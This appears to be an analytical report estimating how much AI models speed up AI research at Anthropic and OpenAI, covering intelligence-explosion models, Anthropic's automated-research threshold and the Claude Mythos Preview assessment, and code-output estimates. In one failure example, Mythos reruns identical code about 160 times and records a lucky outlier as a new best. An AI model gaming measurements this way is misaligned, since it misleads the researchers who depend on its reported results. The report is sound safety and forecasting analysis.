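Here *g<sub>E</sub>* is the growth rate of efficiency, *g<sub>C</sub>* is the rate of decline in the share of tasks that only people can do, and *g<sub>R</sub>* is the growth rate of research input over the same past period. All three are logarithmic rates. The efficiency returns, *r<sub>E</sub>*, have the same form as Eth and Davidson's *r*. The slower of the two margins eventually limits the pace, so a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

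Tadepalli estimates that efficiency has grown 2.5x a year (a log growth rate of 0.92) and research staff 2.4x a year (0.86). Dividing the first log rate by the second gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the growth of capability from METR's time horizon. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer. Given how working hours are distributed across METR's tasks by length, each doubling of the time horizon removes about 60% of the work that still needs people. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli credits 46% of its growth to software. The resulting estimate of capability returns is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

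The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Including all tasks above one hour gives a much slower decline, but the capability returns would still be about 1.4 (own arithmetic). METR's tasks are tidier than most research, so capability in research could be lower than estimated but still grow at the same rate.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from the published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on how the ranges were chosen. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is firmer, because efficiency had lower returns than capability in 80% of the simulations.

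Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all five other inputs would remove only 24%. When simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, an explosion occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth and in none of the slowest fifth.

Compute enters this model only as inference compute. Tadepalli states that the conditions don't cover limits on training or experiment compute, so a lab could satisfy both and still stall because it had too few chips to test its ideas. One of Tadepalli's alternative inputs, which counts experiment compute as part of past research effort, hints at how much this could matter. It raises the growth of research input from 0.86 to about 1.15 a year and lowers the efficiency returns to 0.80 (own arithmetic). The model also assumes that some tasks remain human-only at every level of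 technology, and it treats better-than-human judgement about which experiments to run only as a gain in efficiency. It therefore describes the approach to full automation better than the period after it, where Davidson and Houlden begin.

The 49% and the 60% are also answers to different questions. Tadepalli's condition is about whether acceleration would continue indefinitely, while Davidson and Houlden ask how much progress fits into a year. If *s* is one half and a lab's software improves eight times as fast as before, the lab would gain four years of total progress in a year by holding that pace, without accelerating further (own arithmetic). Returns slightly below 1 would therefore not prevent a large burst of progress.

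### Whether scale-dependent gains undermine the models

Both models take their rates from years when training compute was growing quickly. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured software progress came from methods that save more compute in larger runs. If so, part of that progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

Davidson and Houlden anticipated this when they cut *r* from 3 to 1.7. They based the cut on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 16 months when measured at fixed capability and every 9 months by another method. Forethought's later note gives doubling times for language models of 7 months with growing compute and 13 months without it, which imply almost the same correction. Using these figures would lower the median *r* only from 1.2 to about 1.1 (own arithmetic).

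But they corrected only *r*. They still apply the initial speedup of 8x to a pace of software progress that was partly due to growing compute. If software progresses at 7/13 of the measured pace when chips are fixed, everything in the simulation takes almost twice as long. In the median case, the first year then brings 2.3 years of total progress instead of a little over three, or 2.6 instead of 4.4 with the more distant limit (own arithmetic, leaving *r* at 1.2). This assumes that post-training depends on scale as much as pre-training does, which nobody has measured. Forethought thinks reinforcement learning for reasoning probably works better at larger scale, since small models succeed too rarely to learn much from their successes.

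Tadepalli's result is more fragile because the efficiency returns start so close to 1. The rate of 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. The other half is split equally among an estimate for image recognition, the estimate of 2.7x a year for language-model pre-training, and the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found to be independent of scale, which are only 0.09 a year. Raising the weight of this last estimate from 17% to 23%, and reducing the others in proportion, would bring the efficiency returns below 1. Dropping it would raise them to 1.26 (own arithmetic).

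The 0.09 figure is too low for this purpose, though, because it leaves out the transformer, and a lab with fixed chips could still gain a great deal from a comparable discovery. Pre-training efficiency at constant scale doubled every 13 months, a growth rate of about 0.64 a year. Using that rate by itself gives efficiency returns of 0.74, and substituting it for the 0.09 gives 1.17 (own arithmetic). But it measures training rather than inference, and nearly all of it comes from the transformer.

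It also matters whether a lab with a fixed stock of chips could find the next such method. Josephson reports that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, which makes a software-only explosion harder. But the lab can keep testing ideas at the scale it has reached. Forethought adds that methods with large benefits at scale are easier to discover in large runs, where even a badly built transformer would clearly beat an LSTM. The lab does lose access to methods that start to help only in runs larger than its chips can support.

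A higher estimate of past software progress would instead raise the returns. In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho argues that some analyses of an explosion rely on rates that are too low. Replacing the 2.7x a year in Tadepalli's average with Ho's personal best guess of 10x would raise the efficiency returns to 1.32 (own arithmetic). But the 10x also covers a period when compute was growing, so it may include some gains that would not be possible with a fixed stock of chips.

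## Claude Mythos Preview: fourfold productivity and less than twofold progress

Models of a software intelligence explosion start from an assumed speedup of research. In April 2026, Anthropic had to estimate the speedup from Claude Mythos Preview, a model its researchers were already using. It had given staff an early version on February 24. Outside the company, it offered the model only to selected partners for defensive security work, because Mythos was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

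Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published on April 7, reports that technical staff estimated the model made them about four times as productive, but the company put the speedup of overall progress at less than 2x. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought the true productivity gain was far below 4x. He also thought that a real 4x gain would bring progress much closer to doubling than Anthropic allowed.

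### The threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models, includes a threshold for automated research. A model reaches this threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research dramatically accelerates AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company then commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap whatever its competitors do. The roadmap is a public list of planned improvements in security, alignment and safeguards.

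The February version of the policy described the second condition as an ability to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic revised the text in early April, explaining that readers could take this to mean doubling progress in AI capabilities or doubling researchers' productivity. The company chose the first meaning, which is much harder to satisfy. Under Redwood Research's rule of thumb, doubling the speed of all staff makes total progress only 1.3 times as fast (own arithmetic). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists three more revisions by July 8, so the current wording may differ.

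Anthropic also counts only the speedup attributable to AI, because extra staff or chips don't create the feedback loop that the threshold is meant to catch early. It therefore first checks whether its models are improving faster than before. If they aren't, it considers it reasonably safe to assume that AI isn't speeding up research much. If they are, it looks for the cause. This check could miss a real speedup from AI if something else, such as slower growth in compute, were holding progress back at the same time.

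### The bend in the capability trend

Anthropic built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for this check. It used about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so it can score a model with results on only some of the benchmarks. The scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

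Anthropic then plotted its own models by date, keeping only those that beat its previous best score, and fitted one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones. The later slope divided by the earlier one is the observed speedup of total progress. Anthropic calculated this ratio with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos and got values from 1.86 to 4.3.

Even the lowest ratio is close to a doubling, but the range depends on very few models. Mythos's score is also uncertain, because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure it precisely. A different but equally reasonable set of benchmarks could make the bend larger or smaller.

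Progress could have sped up without faster research. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reads a later version of Anthropic's chart as showing about six months of progress in two months. He thinks the most likely causes are chance, Anthropic catching up on an index where it had lagged, or an unusually large increase in training compute. Mythos costs about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests it is about five times as large.

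A larger training run could account for the whole jump. If training compute and software efficiency normally each grow 4x a year, four extra months of progress correspond to 2.5 times as much effective compute. A training run 2.5 times as large as the trend predicts would supply that without any change in software (own arithmetic). Anthropic has not published Mythos's training compute, so nobody outside the company can check this.

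Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released on April 16, fell almost exactly on the old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that Mythos was above trend because of its size. Opus 4.7 is only one model, but a lasting speedup of research should have raised it above trend too. An unusually large increase in training compute, by contrast, is not something a lab can repeat every two months.

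### Why Anthropic ruled out an AI-driven doubling

Anthropic gives four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the speed of progress. The most direct is that it traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers. The people involved confirmed in interviews that they had made these advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic keeps the advances secret and gave more detail only to external reviewers, so other outsiders can't check this. The evidence also doesn't show where any unidentified gains came from.

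The timing supports Anthropic here. The researchers who built Mythos could only use earlier models, and in February staff put their average gain from Claude Opus 4.6 at 2.5x. Even if that estimate is right, Redwood Research's constants imply total progress only 1.4 times as fast as without AI (own arithmetic), which is below the lowest slope ratio. Opus 4.6 also arrived too late to help with most of the work on Mythos. Todd likewise concludes that the reported gains from Opus 4.6 could not have caused a jump of that size.

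Another reason is that early reports described major research contributions by Mythos that looked smaller when Anthropic investigated them. The contributions were real, but some of what had looked like independent discovery was Mythos reliably carrying out a plan that a person had specified. In other cases, the credit became less clear after Anthropic reconstructed the full sequence of events. Anthropic followed up only on positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that people had underrated.

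Anthropic also argues that the slope measures past progress, while the threshold concerns future progress. Any AI contribution to the bend would have come from the models that helped build Mythos, and Mythos's own contribution will show only in its successors. Greenblatt replied that this gets the implication backward, because if less capable models had already caused a large acceleration, Mythos should cause an even larger one. He called this a minor or moderate issue, but it weakens Anthropic's argument considerably. The slope can't measure Mythos's own effect, as Anthropic says, but an AI-driven bend would still have been a reason to expect Mythos to cross the threshold. The evidence from the interviews prevents that inference.

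The remaining reason concerns how productivity converts into progress. But Anthropic gives most weight to daily experience when it explains its overall verdict: after weeks of use, Mythos did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought that Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents.

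Mythos beat the best human results on the company's suite of automated research tasks, so formal tests no longer helped much, and examples of its failures are more informative. In one, a user asked Mythos to make some code run faster. At the end of the job, it ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best. An AI researcher that works this way produces more results per person but wastes the experiments that software progress depends on.

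An outside tester was more impressed. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, Mythos rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. The tester estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, implement and test them. But the problem had a clear measure of success and quick feedback, so it was easier to automate than most research. Anthropic concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold, but was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

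### Converting 4x productivity into progress

Anthropic argues that a productivity gain on individual tasks doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because researchers need compute to test promising ideas at scale. The company combined the 4x gain with its best estimate of how strongly progress responds to researchers' output, and estimated that total progress sped up by less than 2x. It estimated that reaching 2x this way would take roughly ten times the observed gain. It didn't publish the formula or the constants.

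Redwood Research published both in Greenblatt's rule of thumb for the software progress speedup:

*m = L<sup>0.55</sup> · K<sup>0.45</sup>*

Here *L* is the serial labour speedup and *K* is the growth in experiment compute. With *K* unchanged and software's share at two thirds, a 4x labour speedup makes total progress about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the pace of total progress requires a 2.5x software speedup, which requires a labour speedup of 2.5<sup>1/0.55</sup>, or about 5.3x.

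The table varies the labour exponent across the range Greenblatt considers plausible and leaves everything else unchanged. It also includes 0.25, the exponent at which Anthropic's claim would be correct. All results are this report's own calculations, except for the first three at 0.55.

| Labour exponent | Software speedup at 4x labour | Total speedup at 4x labour | Labour speedup needed to double total progress | Total speedup at 40x labour |
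|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.4x | 1.3x | 39x | 2.0x |
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x | 2.3x |
| 0.55 | 2.15x | 1.75x | 5.3x | 5.4x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x | 9.2x |

Anthropic's conclusion that a 4x productivity gain leaves progress below 2x depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well. It holds narrowly at Greenblatt's central value. At an exponent of 0.7, the gain that staff reported would already have put the company over its threshold.

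The claim about a tenfold larger gain is harder to defend. Ten times the observed gain is 40x, which under Greenblatt's constants would make total progress 5.4 times as fast. Greenblatt was very sceptical of Anthropic's figure. He also cited a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which, as he understood it, a doubling requires a labour speedup of around 8x. He wrote that if Anthropic was basing decisions on its own model, and that model gave much less cause for concern than the public ones, it should publish the model or let outsiders review it.

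Some reasonable assumptions lead to a figure near Anthropic's. If software accounts for only half of total progress, Greenblatt's lower exponent of 0.3 implies that total progress doubles at a 40x speedup. The formula may fail for speedups this large, and Greenblatt trusts it only for increases below about 30x. If labour and compute are complements, with *ρ* at −0.4 and equal weights, doubling total progress takes a labour speedup of 11x when software's share is two thirds and 22x when it is one half. If compute instead has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, it takes about 560x when software's share is two thirds (own arithmetic throughout).

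Greenblatt's formula leaves out diminishing returns, which may explain more of the gap because Anthropic describes its threshold as roughly two years of progress in one. Suppose that research effort and software efficiency would both have tripled each year without AI, as in the calibration of Cunningham and colleagues, and that Greenblatt's other constants stay the same. A single jump to 4x labour would then produce 1.34 years of progress in the first year. Two years of progress in that year would take a jump to about 37x (own arithmetic).

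That is almost exactly ten times the observed gain. Anthropic mentions diminishing returns but doesn't show its calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. The calculation also assumes that AI stops improving after the jump. Staff estimates rose from 2.5x to 4x in two months, and a gain that keeps growing offsets some of the loss from harder problems.

### How far to trust the 4x

The Mythos system card gave neither the survey question nor a definition of productivity. Greenblatt objected to the omission because the survey was almost the only direct public evidence of acceleration from a model that outsiders could not use. Anthropic supplied the details nine days later.

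According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* (2026), the figure came from an informal Slack poll of employees. They estimated how their output in the past week compared with what they would have produced without any AI model. The 130 who replied chose among eight answers, from 1x to 20x or more. The instructions asked for a quick estimate and used an example to direct people to core projects that their team would pursue with or without AI.

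That example excludes some of the low-value work that people take on only because AI makes it easy. But the question is still about an individual's output, while Greenblatt's *L* describes the whole company. If one person's work has to wait for another's, or for a meeting or an experiment, the company gains less than its employees do individually.

The respondents were volunteers, and people who had not made meaningful use of Mythos were told to skip the question. If the respondents made up half of the technical staff and the other half had gained only 2x, the geometric mean for everyone would be 2.8x. Total progress would then be 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.75 (own arithmetic with Greenblatt's constants). Anthropic considers the poll moderately useful for following changes over time but is very unsure of the number. It doesn't expect quick answers to be reliable, especially since many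 employees now do different kinds of work than they did when models were weaker.

Experimental evidence suggests that people overestimate these gains. In a study from early 2025, METR found that software developers overestimated AI's effect on the time their tasks took by 40 percentage points on average. With a 4x gain, work takes 25% of the time it would take without AI. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same margin, the true figure would be 65%, a speedup of 1.54x (own arithmetic). But this error was measured with the tools of early 2025, and it may not apply to Mythos or stay the same size when the gains are larger.

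METR's survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026 is another reason for caution. METR's own employees, who knew about the earlier result, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had given at least two estimates of 10x or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

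Other measurements also tend to overstate productivity gains. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated time savings of 1.5x to 13x for seven METR technical staff on tasks they did in January with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The author considers these figures a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower, since people give AI the tasks on which it saves the most time.

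Estimates can also be too low. When METR (2026) repeated its experiment with newer tools, more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. METR concluded that its measured effect was probably a lower bound. Experiments now miss many of the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, while an open poll probably attracts those people.

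Greenblatt's own estimate of the serial labour speedup at Anthropic was about 1.55x, and about 1.75x for research engineering alone, though he stressed that both were rough guesses. He believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about it would put the speedup closer to 1.5x than to 4x. If it had really been 4x, he would have cut his median estimate of the time until AI matches human researchers from five years to two and a half, mostly because AI would already have been more capable than he had thought.

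Greenblatt wanted Anthropic, or preferably an outside group, to survey employees who understood the different definitions of a speedup, even if the sample was not representative. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about the value of other people's work.

A better estimate of the labour speedup would reduce the uncertainty more than a better estimate of the exponent. With a labour speedup of 1.55x, total progress is about 1.18 times as fast as without AI, and exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 give a range of only 1.09 to 1.24. With a speedup of 4x, the same exponents give 1.3 to 2.1 (own arithmetic). If Greenblatt's estimate was right, Anthropic was well short of its threshold in April 2026, whatever the exponent.

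## Eight times the code: Thomas Kwa's estimate of research speed at Anthropic

The April estimates of Anthropic's labour speedup rest on the impressions of its staff or of Greenblatt. In July 2026 Kwa derived an estimate from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce, which the company can count. His note is one of the rough research updates in METR's *Notes*. Its conclusions are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person besides Kwa did.

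The code figure comes from *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic post on how much of the company's AI development is now done by its models. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day into the company's codebase as they had before coding agents. The post gives both 2024 and 2021–2025 as the baseline, while Kwa uses 2021–2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 through 2024, so 2024 alone and 2021–2024 give the same result. It then rose to 2.5 times the baseline in the last quarter of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the merged code, up from a few percent before February 2025.

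Anthropic adds that 8x is almost certainly higher than the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. The figure is also an average over everyone who contributed code in the preceding twelve months, so a few very prolific engineers could raise it a lot even if the median engineer's output stayed the same.

### From code to research

Research takes code and other work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. Kwa combines the two with the production functions that economists use for labour and compute. In the Cobb-Douglas version, the serial labour speedup *U* is

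*U = M<sup>β</sup>*

where *M* is the growth in code output and *β* is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. The formula assumes that AI does nothing for the other work and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa sets *β* at one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and gets 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.83.

Kwa is quite unsure of *β*, the share of their time researchers spent on code, and keeps it fixed only for simplicity, but the result depends on it heavily. The speedup is 2.3x if the share is 40% and 3.5x if it is 60%. At one third it is exactly 2x, so his claim that the speedup exceeds 2x holds only if researchers spent more than a third of their time on code (own arithmetic).

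### Why the elasticity hardly matters

The Cobb-Douglas function sets the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work at 1, but nobody has measured the true value. When coding gets faster, researchers will spend less time on it if coding and other work are complements, and more if they are substitutes. Kwa assumes researchers divide their time to get the most research done, and works backwards from the eightfold increase in code output to the coding speed that would explain it.

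| Elasticity *σ* | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent on code | Labour speedup if code output is 8x | Labour speedup if coding per hour is 8x (own arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x | 2.0x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x | 2.2x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x | 4.5x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x | 5.7x |

At an elasticity of 0.5, researchers spend only 17% of their time on code, so they must code 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much. The hours they save go into other work, and research as a whole runs 2.75 times as fast. At an elasticity of 2, they spend 83% of their time on code, so coding 4.8 times as fast is enough. Coding speeds up less, but each gain is worth more to them, so the labour speedup is again close to 2.8.

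The last column shows why Kwa prefers code output to speed per hour as a guide. If we know only that coding is eight times as fast, the research speedup could be anywhere from 2.2x to 4.5x as the elasticity goes from 0.5 to 2. Code output already reflects how much time researchers choose to spend coding, which shows how useful more code is to them. If the elasticity is zero, the same eightfold increase in coding speed gives a speedup of 1.8x, as in the 16-hour task that shrank to nine hours.

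That the answer is so stable is partly luck. For elasticities near 1, Kwa's approximation is

*change in ln U ≈ β(1 − β) · [(ln M)² / 2 − ln M] · (σ − 1)*

A higher elasticity implies a smaller gain in coding speed (the negative term in the brackets) but makes any given gain more valuable (the positive term). The two terms cancel when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is *e*², about 7.4. When *M* is 8, the brackets come to only 0.08, and raising the elasticity by one changes the labour speedup by about 2%. The cancellation doesn't depend on *β*, so it doesn't reduce the error from a wrong guess about the share of time spent on code.

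On Kwa's assumptions, an eightfold increase in code also rules out very low elasticities. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only double the time available for the other work, so researchers could use only twice as much code. Kwa considers it reasonable that coding is less than 23 times as fast as before and still takes more than 17% of researchers' time, which implies an elasticity of 0.5 or higher.

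This inference fails if researchers write code they have little use for. Someone confident that ideas and experiments limit research can take the same eightfold increase as evidence that much of the new code has little value. Anthropic gives this view some support by reporting that human code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

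### Low-stakes and high-stakes code

AI probably helps more with a throwaway plotting script than with the code for a large training run. Kwa therefore builds a second model that separates low-stakes code from high-stakes code. In this model, the two are hard to substitute for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. The speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so if low-stakes code becomes 27 times as fast to write, high-stakes code becomes three times as fast.

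If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, an eightfold rise in total lines requires speedups of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code. They then write about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. The value of all their code rises only 6.2-fold, because the scarcer high-stakes code limits it (own arithmetic). The square root of that gives a labour speedup of 2.49x. When Kwa varies the low-stakes share of the old coding time from 30% to 90%, the labour speedup falls from 2.66x to 2.33x. The result is more sensitive to the elasticity than before, changing by up to 17% in either direction.

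In this model, the weights Kwa gives the two kinds of code don't match the time shares he assumes. With matching weights, the range becomes 2.40x to 2.76x, and the speedup rises with the low-stakes share instead of falling (own arithmetic). His conclusion that the speedup exceeds 2x still holds.

### Wordy code, useless code and enjoyable code

The more serious doubts concern *M* itself. AI may write more lines than a person to do the same thing. METR's early-2025 experiment with open-source developers gives a rough measure of this, based on the ten developers who completed some tasks with AI and some without. They added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 that Kwa calls sketchy. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code then gives a labour speedup of only 1.84x to 2.08x.

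Kwa doubts that wordiness inflates the 8x figure by much more than a factor of two. AI was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, and later models reportedly don't write much wordier code, so most of the rise from 2.5x to 8x should be real. Even if the earlier rise to 2.5x was all padding, the remaining 3.2x increase implies a labour speedup of 1.8x under his basic formula (own arithmetic). But he concedes that very fast coding could make code longer, because researchers no longer have time to read it.

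Some new code does something new that hardly matters. At METR, people have used AI to chart all the dependencies between a project's tasks and to redo a project's entire statistical method for a single check. Nobody would have done either by hand. The economic model already accounts for some of this, because it assumes that each additional piece of code is worth less than the one before. Kwa also gives a lower bound on the value of such code. If AI makes such a task 25 times as fast and a researcher still spends an hour on it rather than on core coding by hand, the result must be worth at least 1/25 as much as core code that would take equally long to write by hand.

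Some of the work that people would have skipped without AI is useful. Anthropic says that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in the company's API by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. The errors were real, but nobody would have spent four years on them, so counting the fixes as four years of research would greatly overstate their value.

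The bound of 1/25 holds only if people choose their tasks to advance research. They may also write code with AI because it is fun, and they may misjudge where their time is best spent, just as developers in the METR experiment misjudged how much time AI saved them. Kwa thinks this problem probably grows as AI gets more useful, whereas wordiness should stay closer to a constant factor. Research would also have sped up less than the average suggests if the extra code came mainly from people who build Anthropic's products.

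Kwa concludes that coding agents alone probably make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as fast, with about 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate. He argues that only very large distortions could put the speedup below 2x, but his own central estimate for wordiness alone lowers it to about 2x. His colleague Nate Rush, who also finds 2x plausible, objected to drawing so much from a single metric. Rush wrote that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, there is only about 2.5 times as much real code. The basic formula then gives a speedup of 1.6x (own arithmetic).

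That is almost the same as Greenblatt's guess of 1.55x in April, which corresponds to 2.4 times as much useful code (own arithmetic). The two estimates thus differ mainly in how much of the new code they count as useful. About 2x seems the best estimate from the code data, though the true figure could be somewhat higher because AI also helps with work other than coding. Kwa suggests that Anthropic could narrow the range with little effort by having AI strip every unnecessary line from samples of old and new code and comparing what is left.

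### Two different doublings

Kwa converts the 2.83x figure for researchers into a speedup of research by raising it to the power of 0.55, Greenblatt's exponent for labour, which gives 1.77x. Kwa calls this the speedup of research and development, which is the software progress speedup in this report's terms. With software accounting for two thirds of total progress, total progress is about 1.5 times as fast as it would be without AI (own arithmetic).

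Kwa stops before this last step when he discusses Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. He calculates that a doubling requires a labour speedup of 3.52x, while Redwood Research arrives at about 5.3x with the same exponent. The two figures don't conflict, because they refer to different doublings:

- Software progress doubles when *L*<sup>0.55</sup> = 2, so *L* = 2<sup>1/0.55</sup> ≈ 3.5.
- Total progress doubles when *L*<sup>0.55</sup> = 2.5, because software supplies only two thirds of it, so *L* ≈ 5.3.

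Anthropic's threshold is about the overall pace of its AI progress, so 5.3x is the relevant figure under these constants. At Kwa's 3.5x, overall progress would be only 1.7 times as fast.

| Starting point | Serial labour speedup | Software progress speedup | Total progress speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush's 2.5x real code | 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 8x code at face value | 2.83x | 1.77x | 1.5x |
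| Software progress doubles | 3.5x | 2x | 1.7x |
| Total progress doubles | 5.3x | 2.5x | 2x |

Apart from the figures already credited to Kwa and Redwood Research, the results in the table are this report's own arithmetic, with software's share set at two thirds. In the basic formula, a labour speedup of 3.5x corresponds to about 12 times the old code output, and 5.3x to about 28 times (own arithmetic). The distinction therefore matters a lot to anyone watching code output for signs that Anthropic is near its threshold. Kwa thought in July that 3.5x could come within a year or so.

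### Compute growth outside the threshold

Kwa finds it worrying that Anthropic's threshold leaves out the research speedup from additional chips. He puts compute growth at 3x a year, which at Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45 raises research input by a factor of 3<sup>0.45</sup>, or about 1.6, each year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while the labour speedup reached 3.52x, research input would be 8<sup>0.45</sup> · 2, or 5.1 times as large, but only the factor of two from labour would count towards the threshold.

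Kwa describes this as progress running 5.1 times as fast, which is true only if improvements don't get harder to find. The past trend already includes fast compute growth, so AI's factor of two is the only acceleration relative to that trend in his example. His concern is stronger if compute starts to grow faster than before. Software and total progress would then both speed up, and the threshold would not capture the part of the acceleration that comes from faster compute growth.

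### At 45 times the code

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing has since reported that its engineers contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the three months to the end of September 2026 as in 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. This figure may not count code in the same way as the earlier one. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or make clear how much of the generated code reaches production without human changes.

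Kwa's method loses its main advantage at this level because 45 is far from *e*², so the estimate depends heavily on the elasticity. If half of working time previously went to code, the labour speedup is 3.7x at an elasticity of 0.5, 6.7x at 1 and 12x at 2. The total speedup is then between 1.7x and 3.0x (own arithmetic with Greenblatt's constants, taking the 45x at face value). The 1.9x acceleration that METR found in November, as The Indian Express reported, falls inside this range, but the range is wide enough to include almost any plausible figure.

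Data on how researchers spend their time would now narrow the estimate considerably, because they would spend about 4% of their time on code if the elasticity is 0.5 and 96% if it is 2 (own arithmetic). But coding time has become hard to define, because engineers now spend much of their day directing and reviewing what Claude writes. One employee quoted by Anthropic had not personally written any code for about five months.

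## OpenAI's reports on its own research: agent use, compute and measured progress

Kwa had to infer the pace of research at Anthropic from how much code its staff produce, but OpenAI has published measurements from several stages of its research. It released a report titled *Research acceleration* on September 6, 2026, and a follow-up with the same title on November 18. The November report sorts the evidence into inputs (such as agent use), the process by which researchers turn inputs into better models, and outputs (improvements in the models). Agent use grew more than tenfold within months, but measured output rose only about 17% faster than Epoch AI's trend for frontier models, and that difference may come from the choice of benchmarks.

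### Agent time and spending

OpenAI prices its researchers' use of coding agents at the rates outside customers pay. It counts everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The July figure below comes from a Ukrainian news report, Finance.ua's *OpenAI розкрила, скільки її дослідники витрачають на ШІ-агентів для програмування*. The September figures come from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

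| Agent use per day, at list prices | July | Mid-August | September | October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | $162 | over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | – | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Median spending rose about 15-fold in three months (own arithmetic). But spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model, and a six-hour agent run costs the same whether it fails or succeeds.

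Measuring agent use by runtime avoids the problem of prices. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. In October, they ran for 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, up from 0.5 in May, according to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Assuming a five-day week, the October figure equals about eight agent-workdays per human workday (own arithmetic).

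If each agent-workday were worth a day's work by an extra colleague, every researcher would have the labour of nine people. If the serial speedup is the square root of the parallel one, to allow for duplicated work and coordination, nine people are equivalent to one person working three times as fast. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, this gives a software speedup of 1.8, and with a software share of two thirds, a total speedup of about 1.55 (own arithmetic). An agent-workday could be worth less than a colleague's day, because agents fail at many tasks and may spend hours waiting for a training run, or more, because they do some work much faster than people.

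A reported 124-fold rise in output among OpenAI's research staff almost certainly measures the text that agents generate rather than the research that staff produce. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reported this rise in "output for the typical research employee" since December, in a passage about usage. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) had earlier reported a 56-fold rise in agent-generated text for the median research user between November 2025 and June 2026.

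### Success rates and experiments

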